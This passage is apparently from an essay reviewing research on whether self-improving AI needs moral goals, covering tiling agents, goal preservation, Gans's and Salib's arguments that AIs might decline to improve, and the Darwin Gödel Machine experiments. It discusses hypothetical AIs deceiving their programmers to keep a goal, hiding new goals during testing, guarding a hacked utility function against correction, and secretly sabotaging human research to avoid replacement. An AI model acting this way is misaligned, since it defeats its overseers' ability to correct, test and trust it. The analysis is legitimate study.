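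But the same discussion shows that only some kinds of agent had been proved able to do this. They include the "satisficer", which accepts any action it can prove to be good enough, and the "meliorizer", which looks for an improvement on a fallback policy. There was still no such proof for agents that find the best strategy. This restricts how an agent pursues its goal but leaves open what the goal is. A satisficer may want 100 paperclips or 100 cured patients, and it may have little reason to keep improving itself once it can reliably produce either.

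Another way to avoid the Löbian obstacle is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents could tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its latest information.

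An agent that reasons this way may build a successor whenever the likely gain outweighs the risk. If it were 99.99% confident in each new version, and the risks were independent, it could be about 90% confident in a series of 1,000. That may be enough for a machine that would otherwise make very few paperclips, but it is far too low for designers who, like Yudkowsky in 2008, want a guarantee over a billion changes.

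Some critics doubted that the obstacle mattered even for agents that do use proofs. People predict their own behaviour well enough without proving that their reasoning is sound. Engineers also prove facts about particular programs every day, although no method can do this for all programs. One answer was that someone who relied on ordinary judgement to rewrite their own mind a billion times would end up with very different values, stop functioning, or decide to stop rewriting early. The two sides mainly disagree about how much confidence an agent needs, and an agent needs less confidence if it cares less about mistakes.

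### Which goal judges the future

The tiling agent can't prove enough about its successors. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) avoids that difficulty by studying ideal agents that always choose the best action by their own standards, and examines whether such an agent would want to change its goal.

At each step the agent takes an action, receives information about the world, and scores the history so far with a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor, γ, makes later scores count for less. The action also selects the agent's next utility function or, in another version of the model, its next policy (its rule for choosing actions). In both versions the agent can change itself in practically any way at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do.

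To evaluate a change, the agent has to predict how it would behave afterwards and score the result. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout, but predicts its future behaviour as if the change would have no effect on it.
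- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts that a changed version of itself will act differently.

Their example of the hedonistic agent is a chess player that submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent now averages 0.5 per step, it can expect a total of 5. Typing the command would raise that to the maximum, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. So it types the command, and afterwards its only goal is to keep anyone from changing the function back.

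The ignorant agent is not trying to cheat, but it expects to keep playing chess whether or not it types the command, so it may change its goal for no reason. Designers who do not think about self-modification are likely to build one of these two faulty agents.

The realistic agent predicts that typing the command would make it stop playing properly, and its present utility function gives that future a low score. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for such an agent is essentially non-modifying. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, so another optimal policy might still have modified it. The agent does not need a special penalty for self-modification, and it can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

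These results hold for every goal that concerns the outside world. A hedonistic agent built to cure diseases would replace its goal as readily as the chess player would. However, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's utility does not depend on its changes to itself, so their proofs do not cover an agent that cares about its own design.

The model supports Omohundro's argument about goal preservation but is little help in understanding self-improvement, because its agents already choose perfectly by their own standards and can't get better at choosing. An AI that could gain from improving itself could also make mistakes.

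### Agents that make mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that realistic agents can harm themselves if they are not perfectly rational. They examine four imperfections: an agent might sometimes fail to choose the best action, have goals that differ slightly from human values, model its environment inaccurately, or discount the future at the wrong rate.

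The ability to self-modify can make an imperfect agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and can gradually misalign an agent that began with the right goals. The severity depends on the kind and size of the imperfection.

Small errors could build up in an agent that rewrites itself. Suppose the agent makes a bad choice 0.1% of the time, and its mistakes in rewriting itself raise that rate by a tenth with every version. After 50 versions it would make bad choices nearly 12% of the time. An agent that could not modify itself would still be at 0.1%, because its mistakes would affect the world but not its later decisions.

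The result gives some support to the claim that a self-improving AI must preserve its goal, since an agent that gradually loses its goal may also lose the skills it needs to improve. But if the agent tested each new version and threw away the worse ones, its errors might not accumulate, at least where the tests could detect them.

Three of the four imperfections do not depend on the agent's goal. A paperclip machine and a charitable AI can both misjudge the world, choose badly, or care too little about the future. The fourth, failing to share human values, counts as an imperfection only because Tětek and colleagues measure the agent from a human point of view. Judged by its own goal, a paperclip machine is no worse off for lacking human values.

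### Agents that gain by changing their goals

The realistic agent keeps its goal because a new one would lead it to act differently. But if other agents can see its goal, changing that goal may also change how they treat it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends Omohundro's example of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge into a general argument that many AIs would deliberately change their goals.

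Miller and colleagues describe a case in which an AI would do better by adopting a new goal than by only acting as though it had one. A villain who can scan the AI's utility function threatens to destroy everything the AI values unless it adopts a different utility function. Pretending would not help, because the villain responds to the utility function itself. The example is their reply to the objection that such a change is impossible, since an AI could get the same benefit by behaving as though it had the new goal while keeping the old one.

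They expect an AI to change its utility function only if the change would produce a better result by its current one. In most cases, this also requires that the AI care how other agents treat it, and that those agents can see its goals at least partly.

In a simple case, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice. The AI would have no reason to give it to her afterward, so she doesn't believe the promise and isn't nice. If the AI visibly gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, both could be better off. The same change would make its threats believable. A reputation for honesty might not be enough, because an AI that can rewrite itself could cheat now and repair its reputation later.

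The AI would not want to be honest in every situation. Suppose it is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will go away, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will say so when the castle is strong, so if the AI says nothing, the attacker will know the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 50 on average, while one known to lie always loses 20.

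In bargaining, an AI could gain by becoming stubborn. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. An AI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to threaten it. An AI that did not change its goal in this way could lose a great deal, even to threats that are almost certainly empty. If someone threatens to destroy 10²⁰ paperclips, and the chance that they can do it is only 1 in 10¹², the expected loss is still 100 million paperclips.

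A paperclip machine that expects to meet hostile agents could change its goals so that green paperclips count as bad. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

Alliances can change goals further. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer might each agree to value both products equally. If a powerful third AI then threatened war unless they learned to hate paperclips, they might agree for the sake of the extra thumbtacks. The paperclip maximizer would then oppose its original goal after two changes that each looked worthwhile at the time. It could have prevented this by committing in advance to refuse any change that was bad by its original standard, but the thumbtack maximizer might then have trusted it less.

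Miller and colleagues also consider a world in which many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, can't agree to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each AI devotes a share p of its utility function to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy, and a larger p brings more resources. Competition would push p toward 1, leaving almost no room for the AIs' original goals. The AIs might all end up with nearly the same utility function, but a mixture of aggressive and passive AIs could also survive if, for example, aggressive ones do well against passive ones but badly against each other.

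The March 2020 preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* presented such cases as a challenge to the whole orthogonality thesis. In the published version, Miller and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal in some environment, from a strong form, in which it can do so in every environment. They reject only the strong form, arguing that a more intelligent AI would better understand which goals are useful to have, so in some environments its goals would depend on its intelligence.

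One of their cases comes close to illustrating the claim that a self-improving AI needs moral goals. In a story that opens the paper, a paperclip machine gets permission to keep improving itself by adopting friendlier goals. It has improved itself to roughly human level, and its frightened programmers are considering turning it off. To reassure them, it gives equal weight to paperclips and to what they want. Later it divides its concern equally among paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity, and it makes its code easier to understand. By the time it becomes superintelligent, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips.

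Becoming friendlier helped the machine because people could see its goals and could still turn it off. Judged by its original goal, its best option was to deceive them and keep that goal, and it became friendlier only because it thought it would probably get caught. It might also have hidden a program to restore the old goal later. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would have no such reason to change. If the machine's programmers had been criminals, it would have had the same reason to adopt criminal goals.

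### Goals about the agent's own machinery

Everitt and colleagues left out goals that concern the agent's own design, such as the wish to be stupid in Bostrom's example. Some people think the problem is more general, because a highly capable AI can change anything in the world, including itself. If its goal refers to any part of what makes it intelligent, such as its model of the world or its way of searching for plans, pursuing the goal may damage that part.

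Suppose an AI wants its model of the world to show as many paperclips as possible. It could satisfy this goal by corrupting the model, but it would then know too little about the real world to do much else. An AI that wanted its search method to stay exactly as it is could never replace that method with a better one.

One reply is that such an agent could build a separate AI and leave its own mind alone. The AI with the unchanging search method could design a successor that searches much better and tell it to protect the original. Many people would similarly not want their own minds rebuilt for maximum efficiency but would be happy to have efficient machines work for them. A goal that prevents a program from editing its own code may therefore still allow another form of self-improvement, building a successor.

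The objector can answer that the problem is still circular, because the original agent's plans refer to the new AI and the new AI's goal refers back to the original agent. But every agent that acts in the world has to take some account of itself, and this does not always limit its intelligence. The new AI can protect the original agent's search method and still improve its own.

There is no settled theory of how an agent that can rewrite itself should reason. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models treat an agent as though it stood outside its environment and could describe it in full. A real agent is part of the physical world, so it has to fit its model of the world inside that world and reason about itself as one more object there. Without a good theory of such agents, it is hard to know exactly which goals about an agent's own machinery are workable.

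Some of these goals are moral. An AI might want to stay simple enough for people to understand, or to keep its conscience exactly as its designers built it. Such goals could limit its self-improvement more than the goal of making paperclips would.

### Which limits depend on the goal

An agent with any goal faces the limits on proof if it insists on proofs, and imperfect agents can accumulate errors whatever their goals. Both problems depend on how the agent reasons. A reckless AI with good intentions would avoid the Löbian obstacle the same way a reckless paperclip machine would, by building successors it can't fully verify.

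Other limits apply only to some goals, including goals that an agent can best achieve by becoming simpler, goals about its own machinery, and goals that lead other agents to oppose it. Each group includes some goals that are not immoral. For instance, an AI that wanted to free all farm animals might frighten its owners more than one that wanted to maximize their profits.

In these models, moral goals might make self-improvement harder, whereas the moral-goals version requires them to make it easier. A Gödel machine needs a formal definition of its goal, and a tiling agent has to prove that its actions lead to G. Axioms about the number of paperclips would probably be easier to write than axioms about human welfare, so a friendly AI might be able to prove fewer improvements. However, Petersen's examples show that even paperclips are hard to define completely. An AI could avoid needing such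 a definition by maximizing a reward signal that people control, but then its goal would be the signal, and its good behaviour would depend on those people.

The models leave open what an agent would do if it knew about these limits. An AI that cared about its goal and could not be confident in its successors might decide not to build any.

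## The argument that an AI would decline to improve itself, 2017 to 2026

A LessWrong commenter argued in 2011 that an AI building a more intelligent successor would face the same problem as its designers. In 2017 the economist Joshua Gans argued that this problem could keep even a paperclip machine from becoming dangerous. In 2024 the law professor Peter Salib argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

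Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for an agent that insists on proof, but the obstacle Gans and Salib describe applies to any agent that expects to lose more than it gains by improving itself.

### An economy ruled by power

Gans uses what economists call a jungle economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything, and nobody can form an alliance. Each human has a strength s from 0 to 1 and starts with f(s) units of resources. The AI starts with nothing, and its only goal is to make paperclips.

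If the AI is stronger than every human and can always turn more resources into more paperclips, it ends up with everything. But a paperclip factory today cannot use most of the world's resources, so the AI would first have to invest in better technology. It would keep investing until one more unit of investment made only one more unit of resources usable.

The AI would also have to acquire its strength. Suppose that reaching strength y uses c(y) units of resources. The AI can then take whatever people weaker than y own, which leaves it with

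∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

for making paperclips. If the next people up the scale always own more than it takes to overpower them, the AI will continue until it has taken everything. For example, if overpowering a group uses 3 units and the group owns 5, the AI gains 2. To get started, it must be able to take from the weakest people for free, perhaps by persuading them.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialized goals, because specialists do better work. He also assumes that gaining power takes abilities specific to that task. Under these assumptions, to gain power, a paperclip AI would have to switch on another AI whose goal is power.

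That specialist would use all its resources to gain more power, and would take the weaker paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off, which lets it make at least some.

A research specialist is safer, because it has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The paperclip AI therefore still improves its technology. But it has to get its materials through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that it can't make humans worse off.

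In the model, therefore, an AI declines one kind of improvement whether its goals are good or bad. An AI that wanted power in order to feed the hungry would also refuse to switch on a specialist that would take all its food. The only exception is an AI whose goal is power itself. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a VoxEU column about the model, Gans concludes that the greater risk is a person who deliberately gives an AI that goal. The moral-goals version of the requirement claim needs the reverse, a limit that stops AIs whose goal is power.

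Gans also considers two ways round the obstacle. The paperclip AI might tell the specialist to hand over everything it acquires. Gans replies that the specialist would eventually have to stop gaining power or switch itself off, and would avoid doing either while it saw some chance that more power was needed. Alternatively, a single AI might learn to gain power while keeping its original goal. Gans says his paper can't determine whether this is possible. If it is, the AI takes everything, as it did before he added the two assumptions.

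Gans first described the argument for a general audience in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017). He wrote that a paperclip AI would have to be 100% certain of keeping control before it risked this kind of self-improvement. The journal *AI & Society* published his formal paper in 2026.

In a LessWrong discussion of the column, also titled *AI and the paperclip problem*, one reply argues that the machine doesn't need to be certain of success. A machine working in a factory will make a few paperclips, while a superintelligent successor could make an astronomical number. If the machine values every paperclip equally, a small chance of success may justify building the successor.

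According to the same reply, people who are unsure how to build a safe AI can ask others for help or wait for someone else to solve the problem, because most people have roughly similar values. A paperclip machine can't expect anyone else to build a superintelligence that makes paperclips, so it has more reason than a person to try, even if it will probably fail.

### Why copying an objective may not copy a goal

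The reply to Gans also argued that an AI has code describing its goal, which it could copy far more easily than people can turn their values into code. Another participant answered that an AI could have such code without having it in a module that it can unplug and reuse.

Salib (2024) develops this answer in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He tries to do without two of Gans's assumptions, which he considers too strong. The first is that an AI can improve only by creating narrower AIs specialized in gaining power. The second is that it can't solve alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match those its maker intends. Salib describes AIs as having fears and reasons, but his argument requires only that they act as if they had them.

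Suppose an AI that makes paperclips, AI1, trains a more capable successor, AI2. The simplest way to give AI2 the same goal would be to copy AI1's objective function, the formula that scored AI1 during training. But if that formula gave AI1 credit only for paperclips it made itself, the copy would give AI2 credit only for its own. The two would then compete for metal, and AI2 would be better at getting it.

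AI1 could avoid this by having both systems share a single score that counts every paperclip. It could also retrain itself, so that AI2 replaced it. Salib thinks neither method would be enough, because AI1's goal may not be the score. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, and the AI may learn a goal that only coincided with the reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests. Each chest used up one key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key the AI collected let it open another chest. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

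AI1 might similarly have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. AI2, trained with the same score, might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting. AI2 would be an improvement by the humans' formula, but AI1 would see it as a failure because AI2 would cast metal that AI1 wanted to bend.

Salib gives three reasons to expect goal misgeneralization in highly capable AIs. First, many different goals correlate with any given reward, so training is likely to reinforce one of them before it reinforces pursuit of the reward itself. Second, simpler goals are easier to plan around. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast, but would struggle to decide by thinking about how many descendants each choice will produce. Third, developers discard AIs that openly pursue the reward itself, for example by tampering with it.

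If AI1 knows that it values bending, it could reward AI2 for bending. But AI2 might again learn to value something that occurred alongside the reward, such as the sound of bending metal. AI1 also cannot copy its learned goal into AI2, because in present systems that goal is spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody can fully interpret.

Salib argues that even exact copies, which have the same parameters, may not be safe for the original AI, because an AI trained on rewards for its own actions will probably learn a goal that refers to itself, such as "maximize the metal that I bend". Each copy's goal would then be to do the bending itself. Large groups can also act in ways that none of their members intended, as governments and companies do.

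The argument is strongest for AIs that learn their goals through training, since a goal stored as text is easier to pass on. But training can distort any goal. An AI trained to care for patients might instead learn to value normal thermometer readings, and it would have as much reason as the bending machine to worry about its successor's goals. So if Salib is right, the difficulty of preserving goals applies to moral and indifferent goals alike.

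### Three abilities and six orders of arrival

An AI will refuse to improve itself for Salib's reason only if it understands the danger and cannot align its successor with its own goals. Salib therefore identifies three relevant abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a more capable system. The AI's behavior depends on the order in which it acquires them.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to humans, at first sight |
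|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves as far as it can without pausing | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has both of the other abilities | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
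| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely see the risk first and learn alignment last. He assumes that AIs become generally more capable over time and so tend to solve easier problems before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable AI might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same understanding plus the ability to do research beyond what people have achieved.

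Alignment comes last because, as far as anyone knows, few of the capable AIs that could be built would share their maker's goals. A researcher trying to build one that does will probably find many ways to make AIs more capable before finding a way to align them.

Salib thinks experience supports this order. Most people can understand why a hostile machine would be dangerous, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risks of powerful AI, including the risk to other AIs, but did not seem very good at AI research.

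Explaining a risk is easier than recognizing it in one's own situation, though. A student can explain compound interest and still ignore it when borrowing money. An AI might likewise describe the danger of successors with different goals but not apply the argument to itself, or not care which goals its successor has.

Salib recognizes that his order could be wrong, but argues that most alternatives would also be fairly safe. If aligning a successor were easier than building a more capable AI, people would probably solve alignment soon, since they can already build more capable AIs. But the method would serve whoever used it first. A paperclip machine that aligned its successor with its own goal would still be dangerous to people, and it might find alignment easy for reasons that don't apply to people.

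If alignment came before an AI could see the risk, it would have to happen without deliberate effort. Salib suggests that any sufficiently capable AI might discover the same moral facts and adopt them. This would make the agents reading of the subset claim true and the orthogonality thesis false. Self-improvement would then be safer for the AI, because it could expect its successor to share its morals. But Salib treats this as a remote possibility, and the rest of his argument assumes that intelligence and goals are independent.

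### Cheaper tests and safer upgrades

One reply to Salib is that an AI might find it easier than people do to align a successor. It could make experimental copies of itself, change one at a time, and delete each copy after a short task. It could also make small changes, check the results, and keep backups. Experiments have since shown that one model can pass some of its traits to another through training data, which could help an AI if it passed on the traits it wanted to keep.

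Salib, posting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, answered that a changed AI would not want to return to its old goals. He thought the original AI might be able to predict a change in its values just before it happened, but doubted it could do so without monitoring the relevant parameters.

The objection that a modified AI might refuse to be changed back matters most when the AI modifies its only copy. If the original stays in charge and tests the new version separately, it can restore a backup without the new version's consent, but it has to notice that the goals have changed. A more capable version might hide its new goals during testing, a problem people also face when they test AIs. The original AI might work faster than people or understand its own mind better, but neither advantage guarantees that it can detect the deception.

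Another reply is that many upgrades need no retraining. An AI could move to faster processors, buy more memory, gather better information, or train narrow AIs for particular tasks. It might also find a more efficient algorithm and prove that it gives the same outputs as the old one. These changes leave the AI's learned goal in place or affect it only slightly.

Salib accepts that some upgrades are less risky, but he expects them to produce smaller gains. He also thinks that a speed increase alone could change an AI's priorities. A simulated human brain running thousands of times faster would find ordinary conversation unbearably slow, and might come to want different things. Designing new hardware could also involve projects that people might discover and stop, such as building a chip factory.

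The reply about retraining has become stronger now that AI agents can rewrite their harness, the software around the model, without changing the model. This could still alter what the agent does, but the agent doesn't have to train a new model and hope that the right goal emerges. Salib's argument therefore allows a good deal of self-improvement, though perhaps not enough to reach superintelligence.

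*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI produced by training might work out how to build another AI that is easier to understand. Later versions could then inspect their goals directly. The page concludes, as Omohundro did, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. Salib would answer that greater intelligence serves a goal only if the more intelligent system still has that goal.

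### When the gain justifies the risk

The earlier calculation about an upgrade that might double a machine's output of paperclips can be extended, again with invented numbers, to cases where losing the goal is worse than achieving nothing. Let the AI score every outcome by its present goal, and let staying as it is have a value of 1. A successor that keeps the goal produces k, one that loses it produces d, and the goal survives with probability p. The AI should upgrade if

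kp + d(1 − p) > 1.

Rearranging this, and assuming that k is greater than d, gives

p > (1 − d) / (k − d).

A paperclip machine might have a successor that would make ten times as many paperclips if it kept the goal, and none if it lost it. Here k is 10 and d is 0, so the machine should upgrade if p, the chance that the successor keeps the goal, is above 0.1. If the successor could make a million times as many, p would only need to be above one in a million. Gans's demand for complete certainty is therefore too strong for a machine that values every paperclip equally.

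For an AI that cares about people, a good successor would again produce 10, but one that lost the goal might harm people, which this AI counts as worse than doing nothing. If d is −20, p must be above 21/30, or 0.7, for building the successor to be worthwhile. Moral concern therefore makes the AI much more cautious, even though the possible gain is the same.

An AI that has nearly finished its task has little to gain from an upgrade. If a successor could raise the result by only 2%, with k at 1.02 and d at 0, upgrading is worthwhile only if p, the chance of preserving the goal, is above about 0.98. An AI that is indifferent to people may therefore still refuse an upgrade with a 95% chance of preserving its goal.

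Small risks add up over many upgrades, as in Yudkowsky's case of a billion changes. If each step is independent and has a 99% chance of survival, the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 37%. The table applies the same three examples to a series of 100 steps, where k and d now stand for the result of the whole series.

| Illustrative AI | Chance of survival needed for the whole series | Chance needed at each of 100 steps |
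|---|---|---|
| Paperclip machine with much to gain | 10% | 97.7% |
| AI that cares about harm | 70% | 99.6% |
| AI with a nearly finished task | 98% | 99.98% |

At 99% per step, the series has an expected value of about 3.7 for the paperclip machine, which should go through with it, and about −9 for the AI that cares about harm, which should refuse.

So the content of a goal affects self-improvement. But in these examples moral concern holds the AI back, while the moral-goals version requires indifferent goals to hold it back more. The earlier reply that people would trust a friendly AI more also has some force here, since their help in checking successors would raise p. But an indifferent AI might get the same help by pretending to be friendly.

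The example doesn't show that moral AIs are always more cautious. An AI that could cure every disease by improving itself might have a k of 100. With d still at −20, p would only need to be above 0.175. An indifferent AI could also consider some outcomes very bad. If it loved paperclips and hated staples, a successor that made staples would be worse for it than one that made nothing. An AI's caution depends on how it values success and failure, and moral goals often make failure worse than nothing.

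### Who decides whether the AI improves

An AI's reluctance matters less if people make the decision. Salib acknowledges that humans could push AIs past the human level against the AIs' wishes. He also warns that people might use narrow AI systems that are unaware of their own goals to build more capable ones. He doesn't count this as self-improvement, but it could produce the same superintelligence.

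*Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving, as an AI?* (KvmanThinking, 2025) resumed the debate in November 2025. The post argues that an AI would need to be highly intelligent to improve itself without losing its values, and that an AI that intelligent could take over the world without improving further. One participant, Josh Snider, agreed but thought the point made little difference. He wrote that if AIs become able to improve AIs, their makers will have them do it, and that this had already begun in some ways, since earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT helped create the current ones.

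Another participant, faul_sname, imagined 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a successor because they don't expect it to share their goals. The remaining one builds a successor because it doesn't care or wrongly believes that the successor will share its goals. Competition would then favour AIs that don't protect their values. If this is right, a population of AIs can become more capable without preserving its goals, and preserving them might be a disadvantage.

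KvmanThinking replied that any agent with goals cares whether its successor pursues them, so an agent that did not care would be very unusual. faul_sname answered by pointing to the agents people already use, which are language models running in a loop. If asked to speed up a piece of code for an AI chip, such an agent will probably rearrange the operations and test the results. It is very unlikely to investigate whether the code will help train a rival and sabotage the code if so.

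This example is important because the agent's only goal is narrow and temporary. Making the code faster achieves it, whatever the code later helps to build. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another participant, asked why anyone should be confident that systems able to improve themselves will strongly preserve their values. Charlie Steiner thought self-improvement would probably end with an AI that strongly preserves its values, but could begin with something less coherent, such as a language model or a human.

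Competition could also give an AI that does care about harm a moral reason to upgrade itself, even if it would prefer that nobody did. In the earlier example, such an AI needed at least a 70% chance of success. Suppose it now expects that, if it holds back, there is a 50% chance that a careless rival will build a superintelligence with a value of −20. Not upgrading then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−20), or −9.5. If upgrading first would stop the rival, the AI needs only a 35% chance of success.

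Salib thinks AIs might avoid such a race by cooperating. They could show one another their code, or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. At first, only one or a few AIs might be capable of self-improvement, so fewer parties would have to agree than in a deal among the world's laboratories. He suggests that the AIs might also sabotage human researchers' work by adding bugs, corrupting data or damaging hardware. They would have an additional reason to do this, because people usually stop running old models once they have better ones.

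This hope is in some tension with Salib's earlier argument that an AI can't align its successor because nobody can read the goals hidden in an AI's parameters. For the same reason, reading another AI's code will be of limited use unless the AIs can make commitments in simpler programs that others can check. Salib notes that understanding another AI's code may be hard. Exact copies of an AI don't need to read each other's code, but competing AIs from other companies may behave very differently from those copies.

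An agreement would also have to include each new AI that people built, because one careless AI could restart the race, as in faul_sname's example. AIs that secretly damaged research to protect their own goals would already be acting against their makers. Their refusal might prevent a superintelligence, but it would not be evidence that they were friendly.

Human developers face a similar difficulty. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), a later paper by Gans, models funders who want safe AI and will give up profit to get it. Even under ideal conditions, these funders can't minimize the harm from unrestricted products released by profit-seeking firms, because they can reduce the use of those products only by competing with them after release. The paper concerns human institutions, but it undermines the idea that one careful developer, or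 one careful AI, could control the pace of AI development for everyone.

### Whether progress has reached a plateau

Salib predicted that progress would stop for a time once AIs reached roughly human-level capabilities, at least if the decision is up to the AIs. By "human-level" he meant able to do any cognitive task about as well as an average person. He expected the pause to give people a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

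AI capabilities were still rising in 2026, so the plateau Salib predicted had not appeared. This does not refute him, because the conditions for his prediction may not have been met. People still decided whether to train new models, and Anthropic wrote in June that AI had not yet reached fully autonomous self-improvement. The prediction also applies only if AIs have their way, so it is hard to test while developers direct the work.

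The lack of a runaway intelligence explosion doesn't support him either, because weak feedback could also explain it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. For example, better AI may speed up research, which leads to better AI. The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

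To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a 1% gain in AI capability raises research output by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in research output raises AI capability by 0.8%. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so an initial capability gain of 1% leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the effect dies away. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish between AIs that get better at AI research benchmarks and AIs that get better at economically valuable tasks in general. Progress could therefore plateau on one kind of task while continuing on another.

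None of these explanations requires AIs to be reluctant. Researchers could test for reluctance by giving an AI two equally difficult programming tasks, one that helps to train a successor with different goals and one that does not. Salib's explanation would gain support if the AI consistently did worse on the first task, but only when it understood what the work was for. If it did equally well on both, he could still say that it had no lasting goals to protect. But then his argument requires the AI to care what its successors will want as well as see the risk, and developers who need its help with research have a reason to train it not to care.

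## Self-improving systems without moral goals, 2025 to 2026

Salib's predicted plateau is hard to test while people decide which models to train. Other parts of the dispute are easier to test. Since 2025, researchers have run programs that rewrite their own code, and AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research is done by AI. The programs keep a change if it raises a score, usually on a set of programming problems, and the score does not measure morality.

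### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a short program that gives the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and rewrites whole files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts at the test problems, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. This creates a new agent, which joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents that have high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

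Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing Python software, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. One run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace part of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best attempt. The best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's staff had checked, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

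Some of these improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. The SWE-bench agent had evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same newer model. The SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot, using an OpenAI model, adapted less well and beat the original agent by little more than one percentage point with either Claude model.

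The agents could change their harness, but not the language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They could not change what counted as success, so the experiment does not test whether a system can preserve a goal it is able to rewrite. It does show that a program can improve itself over many rounds without a lasting goal of its own. Each agent received an instruction to add a feature, and the reason to improve came from the surrounding process.

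### Whether the agents got better at improving themselves

Recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense requires later agents to be better at making improvements, not just to score higher. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version of the system | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
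| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always continues from the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

(The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of the problems, so they differ from the scores on the full benchmark.)

When the original agent wrote every change, progress soon slowed, and the final score on SWE-bench was 11 points lower than the full system's. The improved agents were apparently better at producing further improvements. The difference is probably not just luck, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But an advantage over 80 rounds doesn't show that the gains would continue for 800, or grow.

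The version that always continued from its latest working agent made almost no progress, because one bad change made every later change harder. Tětek and colleagues had predicted this kind of accumulating error in agents that modify themselves. Bad changes were also common in the full system, where only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. The archive made these failures much less serious by letting the system return to an earlier agent and try something else.

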